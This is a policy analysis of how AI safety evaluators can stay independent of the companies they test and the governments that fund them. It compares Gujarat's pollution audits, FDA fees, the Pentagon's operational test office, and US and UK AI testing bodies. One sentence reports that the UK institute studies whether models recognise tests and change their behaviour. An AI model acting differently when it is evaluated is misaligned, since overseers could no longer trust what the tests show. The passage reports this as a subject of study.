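Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the normal system, in which each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

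Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

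To check the accuracy of the reports, the researchers sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant that harms the lungs, with most just inside it. But 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

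The experiment covered the eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, got a new one that differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
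- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees a plant, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the new system did more than attract honest firms. But it didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

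Plants in the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because of cleaner water. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the entire legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

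Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Better audits changed behaviour only where a bad result had consequences. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

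### What Gujarat leaves open

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without improving it. With checks alone, audit firms that wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

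All the auditors were private firms, so the experiment can't show whether government employees would have reported more truthfully, or whether a public body needs its own experts. It also provides little evidence about testing software. The auditors were measuring physical quantities against a legal limit, so a second visitor with the same equipment could show that a reading was wrong. An evaluator can rerun a test on a stored copy of an AI model more exactly than anyone can resample a river, but two competent teams may still disagree about why the model failed, and no law sets a limit for most of the abilities they test.

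The Gujarat experiment also did not test whether auditors stay as honest when the industry funds the pool, as it would under most plans for AI testing. The researchers raised the money for the study, so the plants in the new system paid nothing for their audits.

### Fees for reviewing drugs

For more than 30 years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken money from the drug industry while choosing its own reviewers. Under a 1992 law, a company that applies to sell a new drug pays the agency a fee, which now exceeds $4 million for an application with clinical data. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. FDA employees review the application, so a drug maker, unlike the plants in Gujarat, cannot look for a more lenient reviewer.

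The fees paid for about 600 more reviewers in the first five years. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, at first aiming to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

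Critics of the fees that drug companies pay the FDA object mainly to the bargaining that comes with them. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its next set of goals with the industry before Congress renews it, which gives companies a regular say in how the agency uses its staff. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, the work that companies with approved drugs had least reason to want. Review deadlines may also affect the agency's judgment. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs, though FDA officials disputed some of the data.

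Defenders of the fees point out that patients also lose when a useful drug is waiting for review, and that no fee depends on approval. The law also requires Congress to keep up its own funding, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it. On safety, GAO found that the share of drugs withdrawn from sale rose after 1992, but the size of the increase depended on which years it compared.

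An AI testing body could charge fees as the FDA does, but without the deadlines. If five developers shared the UK institute's £66 million budget equally, each would pay about £13 million a year, a small sum for companies of their size. But the FDA collects from many firms, so it can risk annoying any one of them. A body that got a fifth of its income from each of five companies could not, unless the law made them pay. The FDA also has an advantage that doesn't come from fees, because a company can't sell its drug until the agency has the data it wants.

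### Access at the developer's discretion

The UK institute and the US center have no such power. Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and they often need more than an ordinary account provides, such as a version without the usual safeguards or a record of the model's reasoning. A developer can withhold any of this for its own reasons or at another government's request. The White House has made such a request about British testers.

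The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that provide for cooperation with the institute. These can save both sides from negotiating every test afresh, but they create no legal duties, so the institute couldn't sue a company for breaking one. The institute has influence because its experts help companies by attacking their safeguards, and because publicly refusing to cooperate would embarrass a company.

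Some of these agreements also cover matters outside safety. OpenAI's July 2025 agreement covers investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services, as well as work with the institute. A ministry hoping for a data centre has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a late or incomplete model, even if nobody at the institute cares about the investment.

EU rules come closer to making access to models a duty. The AI Office can demand access for its own evaluations. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers of the riskiest models should also give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This removes one cost for outside testers but doesn't settle who chooses them.

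### Gifts of credits and staff time

Companies also give public bodies resources. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect disease outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will not judge AI models, but its funding shows how large a corporate contribution to public work can be. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, about three times the UK institute's annual budget.

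*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are not giving cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing, credits for using its models, and access to the most capable relevant ones. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and dedicated technical support. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them. After a few years of building tools on these models, the lab may find it expensive to switch to a competitor.

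A research lab can live with depending on a company for computing credits, as it does with other suppliers. A testing body would be more exposed, because the company could let the credits lapse after a bad result without giving a reason. Evaluators have to accept free access to an unreleased model because nobody else can supply it, but a government can buy the computing for their other research, so they don't have to accept it from the company. Technical support deserves the most caution, because the company's engineers would be explaining odd results to the testers.

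### Evaluators that refuse payment

Some nonprofits have tried to limit their financial dependence on developers. METR, which measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI models can complete, has relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits, so it depends on the companies to do its work but not to pay its staff.

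More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that proposes common terms for outside testers who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, a company may not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. The signatories also ask companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff.

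These conditions are sensible, but they still allow the practice that went wrong in Gujarat. A company could pay a flat fee that doesn't depend on the findings and still choose a different tester next year. The ban on contingent payment would have to cover contract renewal, and a company rarely has to explain why it didn't renew.

Donations avoid that problem but create others. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for large-scale testing. Donors also have their own opinions about AI. In September 2026, when companies and the White House were looking for evaluators that both could trust, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on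 AI risk. Those ties don't show that any finding was wrong, but an organisation whose donors believe AI is very dangerous has some reason to find danger. Repeat tests would be as useful for checking its work as for checking the work of an auditor that a company favours.

### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board will review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

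*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore be hired before the standards they are supposed to check exist. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

These audits will examine a company's controls rather than test its models for dangerous abilities. Companies will have the same commercial relationship with their auditors that plants in Gujarat had, but without the regulator's licensing or three-year limit. An auditor with a reputation to protect may behave better than one selling reports for $200. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but they say recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight.

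Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but a US Commerce Department agency had raised a similar concern earlier. The NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) recorded concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire, and favoured more federal support for independent testing.

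### The clearinghouse proposal

The day before the companies signed, a think tank published a plan to take the choice of auditor away from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would do four things:

- oversee the firms that audit AI systems
- accredit them against minimum standards
- pay for audits from a fee that AI companies opt into, which would also help new auditors enter the market
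- assign an auditor to each audit as a neutral go-between

The plan leaves auditing to private auditors partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. The federation argues that two of them, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss commissioners. The federation wants Congress to give agencies a role in supervising the private auditors.

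The Gujarat package included both assignment and pooled payment. The federation's four headline recommendations do not include repeat tests or pay for accuracy, though a clearinghouse with authority over auditors could add them. Without those two measures, accreditation would be the main check on quality, and Gujarat's auditors were already certified before the package was introduced.

The opt-in fee is the plan's weakest point. A company that expects a bad audit can stay out, and one that gets a bad audit can leave. In Gujarat, plants that filed no report risked closure and the loss of water and electricity, yet about 30% still did not file in a given year. Some had good excuses, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not file. An AI scheme without penalties would probably lose more of the companies it most needs to examine,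 unless customers, insurers or a law gave them a reason to join.

Random assignment also needs a supply of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A lottery between two of them would leave a company with almost as much influence as choosing its own auditor. Because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex settings should last longer than a year, but this also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

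Even a well-run clearinghouse could certify the wrong thing. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. The center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

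The clearinghouse could come under political pressure. One of the federation's models is financial auditing, in which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects accounting firms under the SEC's supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the four largest firms' inspection results have improved sharply, and discusses whether the firms got better or a deregulatory SEC pressured the board to be more lenient. Outsiders can only speculate, because the board's internal processes are not public. If agencies are losing their independence, as the federation believes, a federal clearinghouse would be vulnerable to such pressure too.

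### Letting the industry run the pool

Other proposals would give an industry-funded body responsibility for both funding and supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC and is funded by its members' fees. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the structure in its policy framework that June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also want an AI version of FINRA.

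The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* makes the practical case for funding testers through members' fees. Companies recruit at market pay, and the fees could cover evaluators and testing equipment without an annual vote in Congress. That would be a large improvement for the US center, which has a $10 million budget. Tech Policy Press argues instead for a pooled fund run by a nonprofit, and notes that any joint fund among competitors would have to deal with antitrust problems.

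Steady income would help a membership-based testing body build expertise, but the companies' influence over it would depend on whether membership is compulsory, who sits on the board, and whether members can vote to cut the budget. A company might support such a body because it expects good testing, or because it hopes, as Richard Olney did in 1892, for very little supervision.

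## What protects testers from their own government?

Public money frees a testing body from the companies it tests, but the officials who control the money can shrink the body, replace its head or stop it publishing. Congress tried to guard against this in weapons testing by creating the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) in 1983 and writing its independence into law. When a defense secretary cut the office in 2025, the law preserved it and its powers over the largest weapons programmes, but most of its staff lost their posts. The US center and the UK institute have no comparable law, and both ran into trouble with governments in 2026.

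### Why Congress wanted an independent weapons tester

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. The armed services have their own test organisations, which judge equipment that the same services chose and want to buy. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), scandals over the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had failed tests, persuaded Congress that these organisations were not enough. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create an independent office.

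The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the office's protections and powers:

- The president appoints a civilian director, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The president can remove the director, but has to tell both houses of Congress why.
- The director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons. The director can take a concern to the Secretary of Defense without anybody's approval.
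- The director can see any Pentagon record the job requires and can send observers to any operational test.
- No major weapon can go beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the early batches, until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

Congress's defense committees must receive that last report exactly as the secretary received it. The secretary can attach comments but cannot rewrite the findings. The director also sends Congress an annual report on all operational testing, and can issue it without the services' comments if those comments are late.

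The law also bars a manufacturer's employees from helping run the operational test of its weapon, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. The director may not hire advisers who worked on the weapon without explaining in writing why they will be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general then reviews each waiver.

Each weapons programme pays for its tests from its own budget, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for their audits. But the director approves the test plan and decides how many weapons the testers need, so the programme cannot choose an easier test.

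The office has published findings the services did not want. In November 2000 its director, Philip Coyle, reported that the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, was "not operationally suitable", largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The Navy's own testers had studied the same tests and judged it suitable for operations from land. A V-22 had crashed during the tests that April, killing 19 marines. Another crashed in December after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four, and the Pentagon did not approve full production until 2005.

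The director cannot block a weapon, however. The Pentagon has to wait for the director's report but can go ahead after a bad one. It can also buy many weapons before it formally approves full production. When it approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, it had already received nearly 1,000 jets.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Only one civilian could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office's leaders could request a review for contractors they thought necessary. According to The Washington Times (2025), Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the office, which oversees the Navy along with other services.

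Hegseth wrote in the memo containing the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk had led, was involved in the review. Musk's company SpaceX is a large Pentagon contractor, which raises the same concern as the cuts at NHTSA, but here too nobody has shown that he influenced the decision.

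Hegseth gave a broader justification that November, saying the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight without it. But it supports shorter tests more than fewer people to judge them.

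Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). But the breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89. All the sources agree that 30 civilian posts were left, a cut of about 63% to 76%.

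| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

According to GAO's breakdown, the office had regained 15 of the 59 lost posts by January 2026, including ten in space and cyber. Land warfare had 19 posts before the order and five afterwards.

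The loss of contractors also made it harder for the office's own staff to get test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the research center that supports the office, also manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When the Pentagon stopped the institute's contract, the office's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months.

Critics objected that nobody else in the Pentagon would do the office's job. One was William LaPlante, a former head of weapons buying whose programmes the office used to judge. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the Pentagon may not get an independent verdict on testing from a weapon's managers or "the people that built it". Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". The watchdog group POGO pointed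 out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that contractors had traditionally filled the gaps in the staff's expertise.

### The test office in 2026

GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual weapons said they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and electronic warfare was a particular gap. They had just lost many of their colleagues and had an interest in saying so, but the staffing figures support their account. GAO did not report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result.

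The office also oversees fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was among those that lost operational oversight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The office still reviews the rifle's live-fire tests. But Congress created the office partly because of the failures of an earlier Army rifle.

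The office does not oversee most weapons on the Pentagon's fast track, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. The law covers major programmes and any others the director designates, so a director with too few people can legally leave the rest off the list.

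The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the military services. More junior officials took on the deputies' duties on top of their own. GAO also noted that the senior deputies had provided continuity when administrations changed. The director has said he is trying to upgrade the posts.

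Public access to the findings then shrank too. The annual report for fiscal year 2025 came out in March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January. On 30 July, according to POGO, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and reading them now requires a Defense Department access card. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

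The concern has some basis, because combining many unclassified facts can reveal something secret. But foreign intelligence services had 25 years to save the old reports, and POGO has posted an archive of them, so removing them mainly inconveniences American readers. Withholding details from future reports would make more sense, though it would also make it harder for outsiders to compare the office's findings with the Pentagon's claims about its weapons.

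### What the law protected

The law partly shaped Hegseth's order. He directed the office to drop "non-statutory" functions and keep its "core statutory function". Unless Congress changed the law, he could not abolish the office, take away its access to records or let a major programme go into full production without its report.

The law gave staff much weaker protection. In May 2025 it said that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff", but it gave no number and did not say who decides what is sufficient. It did not guarantee the deputies' rank, the contractors or the data system. The office's public website had little protection either. Defense News writes that the office has a legal duty to post its reports online, but the section of the law that created the office requires only that Congress receive an unclassified version.

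Congress tried to fill some of these gaps in December 2025. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties and to fund its contracts with federally funded research centers. It still sets no minimum staff or budget. The same annual defense law also added a duty to align operational testing with the aims of the weapons-buying system, which a future secretary could cite when pressing for faster or easier tests.

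The office's defenders in Congress have had trouble getting answers. Lawmakers asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing a spending law, and had not received it by May 2026. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions, including which study had produced the $300 million estimate and whether the services or the defense industry had helped decide which programmes to drop. Warren and Norcross could ask such detailed questions because GAO had audited the office against duties that Congress had already written into law.

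### The US center's directors and its silence

The US center has much less protection. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and renamed it in June 2025 under President Trump. Its directors do not need Senate confirmation, and a president can remove them without giving Congress a reason.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall during onboarding. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

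Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns's past jobs would have raised fair questions about conflicts of interest, because the center tests the models of both his former employers. But the department presumably knew his employment history when it chose him, so those questions do not explain its change of mind well. Political objections to Anthropic would explain it better, although no official has confirmed that they were the reason.

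When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST, the center's parent agency, on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

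By then the center had also stopped publishing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Within days The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center.

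Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials that month after reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026), arguing that published evaluations help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center's reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

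The government has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But the center could leave out those details and still publish its overall conclusions. Both evaluations Budd cited concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and their conclusions suited the administration. They show that the center could do competent public work, but not whether it would have been free to publish an equally critical report on a favoured American company.

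The center was reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for a November article. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Other people see an advantage, because a small division with the president's attention might also get more money.

Both could happen at once. The director of the operational test office also has direct access to a powerful politician, the Secretary of Defense, which makes the office harder for the services to ignore. But unlike the AI center's staff, the director has to send the same findings to Congress. If the White House withheld a finding from the AI center, members of Congress might not know to ask for it.

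### The UK institute and its ministers

The UK institute is part of a ministry, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its director. A minister could change its priorities or close it without a new law.

In practice the institute has had powerful allies. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung was stepping back for personal reasons but would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Leung was also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The institute's two directors also have direct access to the prime minister, and at the end of November they published a letter to him, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter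 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

These connections help warnings reach the top of government quickly, but they also combine two jobs that can conflict. The AI minister thanked Leung both for building the institute and for setting up AI Growth Zones across the country. An adviser responsible for attracting AI investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that might provide it, while a chief technology officer at a testing body may have to embarrass them. Nobody has shown that Leung held back a result, but a prime minister who wanted the institute to say less could easily have asked Leung.

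Parliament has a weaker connection to the institute than Congress has to the operational test office. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the future of work. The institute took almost two months to answer, then offered a date when members would be away at their party conferences, according to a letter of complaint from the committee's chair to the institute's director (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This looks more like poor organisation than concealment. But the operational test office has a legal duty to comply with Congress's requests for information, while the committee chair had to ask the director for a better date and copy in the minister.

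### Seventeen days without American models

The UK institute also depends on the US government for access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute could not legally override the request. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

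A 17-day gap is almost three times as long as the institute took to publish its findings after the Mythos announcement. In that time, a company could finish preparing a model and release it, and the British results would come too late to affect the release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that it research how to verify what AI systems do, and support British firms that check AI systems for customers. The research would give staff useful work if access is interrupted again. Supporting the firms is riskier, because an institute meant to help an industry grow has a reason to overlook the firms' weak work.

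Legislation could give the institute a right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. Companies would then have a legal reason to refuse a request like the White House's, but they would also face conflicting demands from two governments. They might release their models later in Britain than elsewhere, and ministers would have to decide whether early testing was worth the delay.

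## Which arrangements suit AI evaluation bodies?

An AI evaluation body's own staff should always judge the results. The body can safely contract out much of its routine testing, and it can borrow experts to design new tests or help in an emergency, if it controls who they are and what they decide. Cars, aircraft and weapons provide useful precedents, but no agency's arrangement can be copied whole, because AI models are harder to test in several ways.

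### How testing a model differs

NHTSA can buy its test cars from dealers, but AI evaluators can get an unreleased model only from its developer, and they have to trust that the public will get the same one. They can check this only after release, by opening ordinary accounts under other names and repeating some of their tests. Contractors could do that work, since it involves no secrets, and could also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US center's parent agency, NIST, has looked for companies to host and run such models for the center, according to MeriTalk.

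The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that at this scale government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. By contrast, there are too many radio devices for a regulator to test each one. But with so few AI developers, most contractors with the right skills will want work from the companies they test.

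AI test methods also go out of date quickly, whereas NHTSA could set a crash-test speed and use it for years. The UK institute has used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and in spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, The New York Times reported. Once most new models can complete such a test, it no longer shows which of them is more dangerous. The institute is also studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, noted that governments were already requiring evaluations that nobody knew how to carry out comprehensively and reliably. A long contract that fixes the test in advance could therefore leave the buyer with an obsolete one.

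NHTSA can safely publish its crash reports, but a full report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make one. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise: officials would keep the detailed tests secret but publish the threshold that triggers a review. Developers would then know what triggers a review, but outsiders still couldn't catch a mistake in the testing. To catch mistakes, the body needs a second group of people with security clearances. In the United States, clearance at the highest level can take more than a year, and generally only citizens qualify, which excludes many of the country's AI experts.

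Finally, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. No public body can match that for hundreds of people, so each has to decide which jobs most need its own staff.

### Lessons from nine other industries

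In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied who does the auditing in nine industries. Eight of their cases are American: aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, which correspond to designing, running and judging a test.

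They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using rough substitutes for things they could not measure directly:

- uncertainty about the risks, from the length of technical standards and the share still in draft
- possible harm to outsiders, from Britain's National Risk Register
- the cost of verifying a company's claims, from how invasive the tests are
- the sensitivity of the information, from official secrecy rules
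- the rarity of the skills, from salaries
- market concentration, from a standard economic index
- public concern, from the number of Google News results

Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43 and medical software at 2.29. Accounting and radio devices scored 1.43. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where "criticality" (the study's term for the first four factors) and market concentration were high.

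Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first decides whether an audit is critical, and if so gives it to a public body or an auditor that body appoints. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the government considers who already has the staff, skill and access, or could acquire them cheaply. It then picks the auditors whose strengths match those needs. For AI, Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should take part directly in tests of critical risks that need deep access to a model. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' governance and security, and run simpler benchmarks.

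The conclusion is sensible, but the scores do not prove it. AI's average score could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. The low end is close to the score for securities ratings, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. The case for public testing therefore depends on first judging that the risks are serious.

Stein and colleagues also say that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. They assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation shows the problem with this assumption, because they classify it as having heavy public involvement in all three steps, even though manufacturers do most of the certification work on their own aircraft and the FAA missed the 737 MAX's hazards.

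Their best-known conclusion is that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff. They reached it partly by scaling other regulators' staff numbers to the AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The comparison with medical device regulators gave 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and nuclear cybersecurity as many as 2,000. They call these figures rough approximations. Revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed, since a company can double its sales without releasing a new model.

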